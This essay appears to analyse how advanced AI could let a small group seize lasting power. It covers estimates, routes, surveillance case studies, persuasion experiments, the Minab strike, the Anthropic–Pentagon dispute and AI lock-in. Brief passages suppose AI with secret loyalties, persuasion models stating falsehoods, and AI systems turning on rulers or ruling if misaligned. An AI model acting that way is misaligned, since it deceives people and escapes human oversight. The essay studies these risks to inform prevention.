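If superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment, there is about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, according to an estimate that nonplus published on 26 November 2026 and Forethought's newsletter also carried. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total.

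The table lists these three routes first, then others from Forethought and 80,000 Hours. The routes can overlap. For example, a president allied with a company might use military AI or proceed by backsliding.

| Route | How a small group would gain control | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Its rulers already hold one state and use their lead to dominate others | American companies own most AI computing power, and other states can respond |
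| A democratic head of government joins a leading AI company | The leader has lawful authority and the company has the strongest systems | Courts, legislature, elections and rival companies |
| A company leader acts alone | The leader uses exclusive access or secret loyalties | The company's own government can see the threat and has the means to stop it |
| Coup with military AI | Machines obey one official, have a secret loyalty or fall to hackers | Military caution, security testing and the remaining human units |
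| AI-assisted backsliding | An elected leader uses AI to weaken opponents step by step | Voters and judges have years in which to react |
| Economic dominance | A few owners become rich enough to sway or bypass the state | Competition, taxes and competition law |

A government strong enough to stop a company from seizing power may also be strong enough to take the company over, and its leader would then have both lawful authority and the best AI. One commenter under Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the executive branch would then decide whom the systems served. This is a good reason to expect most of the risk to come from heads of government.

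The 23 per cent figure is easy to misread, because it applies only if both of its conditions hold. Suppose that superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that researchers then have a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment. The branch in which both happen contributes

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. On the same assumptions, companies acting alone contribute about 3 per cent. If the chance of solving alignment were only 20 per cent, the whole branch would contribute less than 4 per cent.

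Some researchers are pessimistic about that condition. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Solved alignment should rule out such a takeover, so the chance of solving alignment under those conditions could be no more than about half. Christiano hopes people will do better, but expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

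Raising the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 per cent would make this branch more likely, increasing its probability from about 9 to 15 per cent. The chance of having superintelligence without alignment would fall from 40 to 16 per cent. The change would still be very worthwhile if unaligned superintelligence usually ended in AI takeover, but a larger share of the remaining danger would come from people.

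The 9 per cent covers only part of the total chance of capture, because it leaves out worlds where alignment fails but people seize power first, and worlds where weaker AI is enough. If the chance of capture in those other cases were 5 per cent, they would add another three percentage points (0.60 × 0.05).

The estimate is also about a far more extreme outcome than the capture of a state. A dictator who used AI to make himself impossible to remove in one medium-sized country would not count, because he would not control humanity's future. A junta of 40 people who ruled the whole world would be too large to count. The capture of at least one state must therefore be more likely than a tiny group capturing one and going on to control humanity's future.

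The gap between the two outcomes depends on whether an early lead can grow into worldwide control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* sets out an argument that it could. The first project to build AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, would have to decide whom its systems should obey in unclear cases. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If those systems quickly led to superintelligence, the board could end up acting as a world government. The 80,000 Hours profile is more cautious. Even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions, so a group that seized one institution might still be far from controlling the future.

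### How much weight can the numbers bear?

nonplus gives wide ranges, and even the simple model behind them takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. Breaking a judgement into parts can expose a mistake, but it does not turn the parts into measurements. Suppose a route requires four steps. If each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the route has a chance of about 6 per cent. At 60 per cent a step it has 13 per cent, and at 40 per cent under 3. Few people could say with any confidence which of these step sizes is right, yet the results differ fivefold.

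*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, makes a very different guess, giving a probability of more than 50 per cent that the present course leads to stable autocracy by default. Its author built a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027, but expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two numbers do not directly contradict each other, because stable autocracy is a broader outcome than rule by fewer than 25 people and this guess comes without nonplus's conditions. But they are too far apart for either to be a firm basis for a budget.

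Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe in general. It recommends examining the pathways and the assumptions behind the mathematics, and predicts that new risks will usually resemble old ones, with remedies more readily available than either alarmists or their critics suppose. This is sound advice for studying capture, because coups and backsliding have a long history. But the estimate is still useful. Someone who refuses to give a probability has to decide whether to spend money anyway, and an explicit guess at least shows others where they disagree.

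The best evidence against a high probability of capture is that coups in mature democracies and complete slides into dictatorship are both very rare. Based on history alone, the chance of either in a given country and year would be very low.

Yet even a perfect record does not rule out some risk. Suppose 30 mature democracies have each gone 50 years without a coup, a total of 1,500 country-years. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. Here that upper limit is 0.2 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent for one country over the next 50 years. The real risk is probably much lower, but 1,500 country-years are too few to show that.

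The rarity of coups in mature democracies is almost no evidence about one of nonplus's two largest routes, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies without staging a coup in any of them. It is much more relevant to the route in which a president joins forces with an AI company. Even there, the record comes from countries where plotters needed many human accomplices, and Forethought argues that AI could remove this need. A sceptic can fairly reply that people have often predicted that a new technology would overturn old political patterns. Estimates for democracies should therefore stay low, in line with the record, until AI starts to do the work of those accomplices.

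### Would power stay spread out by default?

Someone can think the routes are possible and still give a low estimate, because rivals, courts and slow adoption may keep obstructing them. Even 80,000 Hours accepts that society might adjust naturally and defend itself successfully.

Competition is the most visible of these defences. If several companies have equally good AI, none can easily overpower the others, and customers can compare their answers. Noahpinion quoted the economist Jason Furman calling the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive". But it also judged that two companies had come to dominate the business and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. In June 2026, Cotra still counted Google alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours suggests that more companies could reach the frontier if progress came to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power a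 model uses while answering.

Cotra replies that today's narrow gaps between companies could widen very quickly once AI does most AI research. Deliberately keeping several companies level would be difficult, and the tighter race would leave less time to work on alignment. Competition between companies also gives little protection against a government that can command all of them. Rival states are a better check on world domination, but they may do nothing for the citizens of a country whose own ruler has captured it.

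Courts and legislatures can stop a plan even when no competitor can. A judge can block an order, and a legislature can refuse money or remove a president. Hadshar said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that these checks evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and human levels of ability, and might not carry over to AI. For example, if a ministry's AI could make and carry out a thousand decisions in the time a court takes to hear one case, judges would always be ruling on decisions already carried out. But a court could stop all thousand by ruling early that the whole programme is illegal, provided that somebody enforced the ruling.

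Slow diffusion may be the best reason for calm in the near term. A model's abilities can jump in a month, but armies take years to buy equipment, ministries are hardly faster, and robots have to be manufactured. A survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours suggests how much this friction might matter. The median researcher gave even odds that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but gave the same odds for it being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions may reflect confusion as well as caution, so the dates deserve little trust.

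Delays in adopting AI protect people only if they use the time to prepare. Competition between countries could also shorten those delays, as Forethought worries it will with autonomous weapons. Adoption could also be dangerously uneven, with a security service using AI well before courts, newspapers and opposition parties do.

Citizens will have AI too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but emphasises that activists can use it to organise, resist and expose corruption. Page hopes AI will help citizens check on politicians, and sees similar gains for laypeople dealing with experts and customers dealing with firms. 80,000 Hours says AI could also allow more direct democracy by making it easier to collect and combine what people want.

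These benefits depend on the public having access to models nearly as good as the government's, which would give citizens a fair chance of finding out what their rulers are doing. If only a few organisations have the best systems, the public's models might not detect slanted official advice, as happens in the Apex story.

Almost everyone also has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, because they could lose out to a rival. A finance minister or a general has as much to fear as a shopkeeper from a president who cannot be removed, and has far more means to resist. 80,000 Hours finds this encouraging, but cautions that people can defend their interests only while they understand what is happening, and that an ambitious leader may remove safeguards once they become inconvenient.

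These defences are strongest where power is already divided. In an established democracy, a plotter would have to defeat courts, voters, companies and much of the elite, probably before AI had spread widely enough to replace them. The rulers of an autocracy have already overcome most domestic opposition. They can begin by using AI to watch and discipline the people they rule, which requires neither a coup nor superintelligence.

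## How do governments already use AI to control people?

Governments have been using AI to watch, sort and punish people for years, mostly with systems far weaker than those in the coup scenarios. Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez examined six such systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (June 2026). They found features that help repression in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ sharply between the two.

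| System | Where | Official purpose | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Solving crimes | Police often log vague reasons for their searches, so audits reveal little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion over when its use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others |
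| Lavender | Gaza, by the Israeli army | Identifying militants | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Finding security threats | Simple rules determine whom the police detain |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares | Police used it to find and detain protesters |

The researchers traced each system through ten stages: idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and present state. They looked for features that support six characteristics of authoritarianism. Coercive capacity is the executive's hold over force and intimidation, and accountability erosion is the weakening of oversight of the executive. Symbolic safeguards are protections that exist on paper but that nobody enforces. Information control includes invasive monitoring and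 manipulation of the news. Anticipatory repression means harassing or arresting people before they act, and boundary control means creating categories of people, often minorities, who lose rights.

Authorities repeatedly joined up separate databases, gave administrative records to the police, exploited gaps in the law and ignored their own rules. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported being arrested just before large public holidays. A 2022 Russian law limits what organisations may do with biometric data but exempts the police and security services.

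Flock Safety's cameras, which operate in more than 6,000 American cities, are much less centralised. The businesses, residents' associations and individuals who buy them own the data. Informal sharing with the police gives federal agents a way around state laws. A would-be ruler could not command these cameras as easily as Moscow's, but a legislature would also find the system harder to dismantle because nobody in particular is responsible for it.

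### Repression does not require good AI

The study's most important finding is that AI can support repression without being accurate or advanced. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines sophisticated cameras with crude rules about whom to detain. It treats emotions, and even changes in skin pores, as signs of criminality.

A repressive government might tolerate a system that mostly flags the wrong people. Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 protest organisers, and a system identifies 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and 9,990 other people, so about 92 per cent of those flagged would not be organisers. Police who had to justify each arrest in court could hardly use such a list, but a government willing to detain almost 11,000 people would catch most of the organisers and frighten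 many others.

Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to identify targets, had a reported error rate of about 10 per cent. The army says that analysts verified whether each target met the criteria of international law. But investigative reporters found that analysts under pressure to meet performance standards spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was male. Requiring human approval is a weak safeguard if reviewers don't have time to question the system's output.

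Six cases cannot show how common these abuses are. The researchers chose surveillance, predictive policing and information control systems with enough public documentation, and left the study of features that might restrain misuse for later work. Their evidence suggests that the type of regime matters more than their conclusion implies. Amsterdam piloted SlimmeCheck, published the results and scrapped the system after audits found bias, while the Russian and Chinese systems are still expanding. But the American and British systems are expanding too, which suggests that democracies can correct such systems but do not always do so.

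### Does surveillance reduce protest?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compared almost three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

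It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Comparing places with many cameras to places with few would be misleading, because officials bought cameras partly because of unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which officials do not control. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that encouraged protest increased unrest less than it did elsewhere. That is fairly good evidence that the technology deterred protest.

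But this was not a controlled experiment, and places that bought more facial recognition may also have hired more police or recruited better informants. News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in China, so tighter censorship could look like fewer protests. The study also measured how often people protested, which is not a direct measure of how secure the regime was, since a regime can survive many protests or fall to one.

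*AI-tocracy* also found that companies with these contracts later developed more software, including for commercial customers. Repression and innovation may therefore have reinforced each other. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a wider decline in the quality of institutions, but governments that were already becoming more repressive might have sought out the technology for that reason.

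Unlike the Chinese statistics, the arrests in Moscow show that police can use a record of who attended the last protest to detain people before the next one.

### Can chatbots change political opinions?

Governments could also use AI to influence what people believe. Experiments have measured how well chatbots persuade willing participants, but not how well chatbots work in actual government propaganda.

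The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, many of them false. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but around 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. A month later, roughly 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained.

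Effects on the choice between candidates can be much smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about ten points. Both American candidates were famous, so voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about them.

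These effects are large enough to decide a close election if they lasted and reached enough people. But participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and many people outside an experiment would ignore one. Opponents could also deploy their own chatbots. A government would gain far more by controlling the assistant that people already used for other things.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to this situation. Its 299 participants consulted models about political questions, and those who used a model with a partisan slant tended to move towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. This supports the worry that a company allied with a ruler could influence people who don't seek out propaganda, although it doesn't show how long the influence would last.

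### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Journalists from Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

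President Trump initially suggested, without evidence, that Iran was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had concluded that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school by mistake. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next to it, and officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described this as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

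The role of AI is less clear. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once and should have checked most of them beforehand. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

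People also made serious mistakes. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but that would not show how carefully anyone examined the recommendation.

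Investigators submitted their findings to the responsible command in April. An official told KEYT that the process had been delayed since then because failures going back years had to be examined. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by late November. The House and Senate have each drafted provisions that would force it to publish them.

The strike was a terrible failure of targeting but not an attempt to seize power. It matters to the argument about capture because soldiers can refuse an unlawful order only if they have the time and information to recognise it as one. Someone who must approve a long list of targets quickly may be a much weaker check than the phrase "human control" suggests.

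### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, are in dispute over who may set limits on military AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these terms. The department vetted the company for 18 months, then granted it a top secret clearance with the restrictions in place.

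In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied its product was essential.

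Two days later the company published its refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of almost anyone's life. He left open the future use of fully autonomous weapons, but said that today's models were too unreliable and that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops.

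Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If Amodei is right about the data the government can legally buy, the department could do much of what he feared while still obeying the law.

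Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made a second, formal determination under a different law. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts.

The California court ruled mainly for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. By then, the government had backed away from its central allegation, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

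On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the formal determination, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority considered Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

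On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

There is a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Amodei is unelected, and a company that could veto military operations would itself hold worrying power. But the department went much further than it needed to by punishing the company, since it could have met this concern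 by choosing another supplier, which the California court said it was free to do.

The dispute shows that a supplier's refusal is a fragile check, because a government that wanted to misuse AI might need only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The dispute does not show that anyone in the government was planning to seize power.

### Democracy was declining before today's AI

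The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies and 7 per cent in liberal democracies, according to the report's figures in Democracy Without Borders. The report found that the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen to that of 1978. For the first time in more than 50 years, it did not classify the United States as a liberal democracy.

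AI does not explain this decline in democracy. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 49 per cent in 2004 to 72 per cent in 2024, according to The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy*. India has nearly 18 per cent of the world's population, so its reclassification as an autocracy accounts for most of that 23-point increase. V-Dem announced the change in 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT.

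V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that the present wave of democratic decline is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent, according to Re: Russia. Dictators in the 1930s destroyed democracies faster without any AI. Leaders can weaken courts or the press in many other ways, and they may buy surveillance systems after they have begun. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare countries with similar politics that adopted it at different times.

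### From today's systems to far stronger ones

In all these cases, people still carry out the government's decisions. Police arrest the protesters whom Sfera identifies, and soldiers launch the strikes that Maven recommends. The central claim about capture is that a ruler could eventually do without such people, and neither this evidence nor the addition of more cameras in Moscow would test that claim.

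The evidence is a better guide to how governments would try to use stronger AI systems than to how effective those systems would be. Officials bought surveillance technology when they feared protest, exempted security services from legal limits and let human review become a formality. Better software will not remove these institutional habits. Estimates of how much a particular system reduces protest or changes opinions are much less likely to carry over to stronger systems.

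More accurate AI could also let a government control the same city with far fewer police, even if every arrest still required a human officer. In the earlier example, the police had almost 11,000 people to detain, which would take about 22 weeks if they could process 500 a week. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of innocent people, the list would shrink to about 1,000, which the same officers could process in two weeks.

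The evidence that AI can replace a ruler's accomplices would be much stronger if a country sharply cut its security forces and kept the same control over its opponents, or if an army's machines carried out an order that its soldiers had refused.

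## Could a regime that rests on AI last for generations?

If a ruler did learn to govern without human soldiers and officials, the harm would depend heavily on how long the regime lasted, though even a short one can be horrific. According to an 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in only four years of rule. A stable totalitarian regime would force everyone into complete subservience to the state and last for centuries or millennia. Its survivors and their descendants would have no chance to rebuild their country, as Cambodians could after the Khmer Rouge fell.

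How long authoritarian capture lasts matters even if the regime is not totalitarian. If people win back the state after 30 years, later generations can repair some of the damage, but if nobody can ever win it back, the loss may fall on most of the people who will ever live there. Anyone who ranks capture above present harms because of its effect on the distant future therefore has to show both that it could happen and that it would last.

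### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a regime has the same probability p of ending in every year. Its chance of surviving n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of surviving 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 25% | about 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 13 and 2 per cent rates come from *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which recorded when 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. In a given year, about 13 per cent of military regimes and 2 per cent of monarchies ended. The 0.1 per cent rate is hypothetical. To reach it, AI would have to make a regime one-twentieth as likely to fall in any year as a post-war monarchy.

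Nobody knows which rate would apply. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI leaves the rate at 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that AI cuts it to 0.1 per cent. The regime then has about a 21 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 3.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Almost all of that 3.7 per cent comes from the unlikely case in which AI cuts the rate. Someone who strongly doubts that AI can entrench a dictatorship may therefore have to take the possibility of a thousand-year regime seriously.

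### What has ended dictatorships

A dictator can lose power without his country becoming a democracy. According to Geddes and colleagues, about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies after the Second World War ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Even when a regime ends, another autocracy can replace it, as happened in Iran in 1979 when clerics replaced the shah's monarchy. A captured state could therefore change hands several times before its people regained control.

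*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years left office after the Cold War. Death accounted for 31 per cent of the exits, revolts for 24 per cent and coups for 10 per cent.

Successful revolts usually had help from inside the regime. In Burkina Faso, several of President Blaise Compaoré's loyalists defected in 2010, soldiers mutinied in 2011, and mass protests forced him out in 2014. Where long-serving rulers stayed in power until they died, their inner circles seem to have agreed on using force. In 2005, Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan ordered his security services to respond violently to protests in the city of Andijan. They obeyed, and he ruled until he died.

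A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would have this kind of agreement without having to win it, and AI surveillance could expose disloyal colleagues before they found each other. AI would therefore most directly reduce the threat of revolts and splits among the elite.

Foreign enemies are harder to deal with. Nazi Germany lasted only 12 years because it lost a world war, and AI weapons protect a regime from invasion only if its enemies do not have better ones. Changing beliefs are a slower threat. A ruler could use AI to censor and persuade, but AI would also bring new ideas and technologies whose effects he could not predict.

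To last, a regime has to withstand all of these threats. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent risk of falling each year, of which revolts and coups account for 1.2 percentage points and everything else for 0.8. Eliminating revolts and coups would raise its chance of surviving a century from 13 to 45 per cent, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about 0.03 per cent.

### Caplan on succession and world government

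The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that the ruler's death is the problem a totalitarian regime most needs to solve. He noted that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long, and asked whether this was inherent or accidental. In an extract on the blog Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

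Caplan thinks outside influences helped to demoralise the successors. A totalitarian regime therefore faces a dilemma, because the country falls behind its rivals if its future leaders are shielded from foreign influences, but those leaders may stop believing in the system if they learn from abroad. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because, as The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out, no rival could overthrow it or show its subjects a freer society. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps to solve the succession problem, and any political movement towards world government. He thinks exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for such a government.

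Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and added on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at less than 1 per cent. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent is about half a per cent per century, which is consistent with that estimate. But the risk would not be spread evenly if AI made the coming decades unusually dangerous.

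Evidence about dictators in general supports only part of Caplan's argument. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place the following year in 87 per cent of cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32 per cent when autocrats left in other ways. Elites want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree on a successor.

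Yet Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who had ruled for 20 years or more. Repression may partly be returning to its earlier level, because such rulers usually become more repressive towards the end. A ruler's death rarely brings democracy, but it often makes life more bearable. An AI that carried on a dead ruler's policies unchanged would prevent that relief, even if it did not prolong the regime.

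### How AI could preserve a ruler's wishes

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed account of how AI might make a regime last. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and conclude that it would be technologically feasible for such AI to hold an institution to one set of goals for millions of years. They say little about how likely this is, and accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build such an institution.

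Judges who apply a written constitution to new problems have to guess what its drafters would have thought. The founders of an AI-based institution could instead discuss difficult cases at length with an AI system, then store the whole system. Whenever an unclear case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, give it the facts and follow its ruling. Even centuries later, the copy's views would not have drifted, because it would have had no experiences since it was stored.

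Keeping several copies protects the stored system from damage. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about three in a million, and with five copies it falls to about one in 100 million. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep them far apart.

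Error correction cannot prevent changes that come from learning. AI systems that run an army or an economy must learn new facts, and this may shift their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests frequently resetting these systems to a state that the institution has tested. Copies with less experience could supervise those with more, and the institution could give several copies the same evidence in different orders to check whether they reach the same verdict. If an argument kept making loyal systems disloyal, the institution could stop them from studying it or, in the extreme, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

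Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. People might still try to overthrow it, so it could assign an AI system to watch each person. By their figures, computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, or around $88,000 a year for each person watched. Few governments could have afforded that, but a hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost to $880 a year.

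Such an institution could, for example, enforce a fixed constitution that guaranteed elections instead of serving a dictator. Citizens might then be unable to overthrow the system but still able to change its policies by voting, which would not be authoritarian capture.

A regime could last for generations without being perfectly stable at the start, because it could use its first decades to become more secure. Suppose its yearly risk of ending starts at 2 per cent and halves at the end of every 25 years. It would have about a 39 per cent chance of surviving its first century and a 37 per cent chance of never ending. Almost all of the risk would fall in that first century, so its opponents would have to succeed early.

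Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about storing information and defending the institution, but they are less certain that anyone could build AI systems whose goals stay fixed.

### Rivals, second thoughts and disloyal machines

Goldstein and Salib object in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that *AGI and Lock-in* largely passes over the most important question about lock-in, which is how an institution could gain uncontested military and economic power over the world. No government has ever had such power. A ruler who captured one country would still face the others. If he halted technological progress, his country would fall behind them, so his AI systems would have to keep learning and their goals might drift. But a regime with rivals can still last. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years, next to a much richer and freer South Korea.

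Rulers can also change their minds. If the AI obeys the ruler's latest order, the regime is exposed to his second thoughts, his old age and anyone who can coerce him. If it enforces his original wishes, it will have to refuse some of his later orders. A dictator who has spent his life escaping constraints may be reluctant to create one that he can never remove. But he could put off the decision until he was dying, when he would have little to lose.

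The AI systems might also fail, or turn against the ruler if they had goals of their own, as Goldstein and Salib suggest they could. Copies of one system would share its flaws, so a majority vote among them would not catch a mistake they all made, and one successful hack might disable much of the regime. Such failures would not necessarily return power to the people. Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment failed, misaligned AI systems would probably rule instead.

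Any forecast over centuries is weak, and even watching a real AI regime for decades would provide little evidence about whether it could last that long. A regime with a 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse has a 36 per cent chance of surviving its first 50 years, while one with a 0.1 per cent risk has a 95 per cent chance. Fifty years of survival would therefore raise the odds that a regime was the more durable of these two kinds by a factor of only 2.6.

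These objections are good reasons to doubt that a regime would last for millions of years. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that it would last a century, because that would require neither control of the world nor flawless AI. Even without AI, a regime that faced the historical rate of collapse for monarchies would have about a one-in-eight chance of lasting a century.

### Protecting the far future with ordinary institutions

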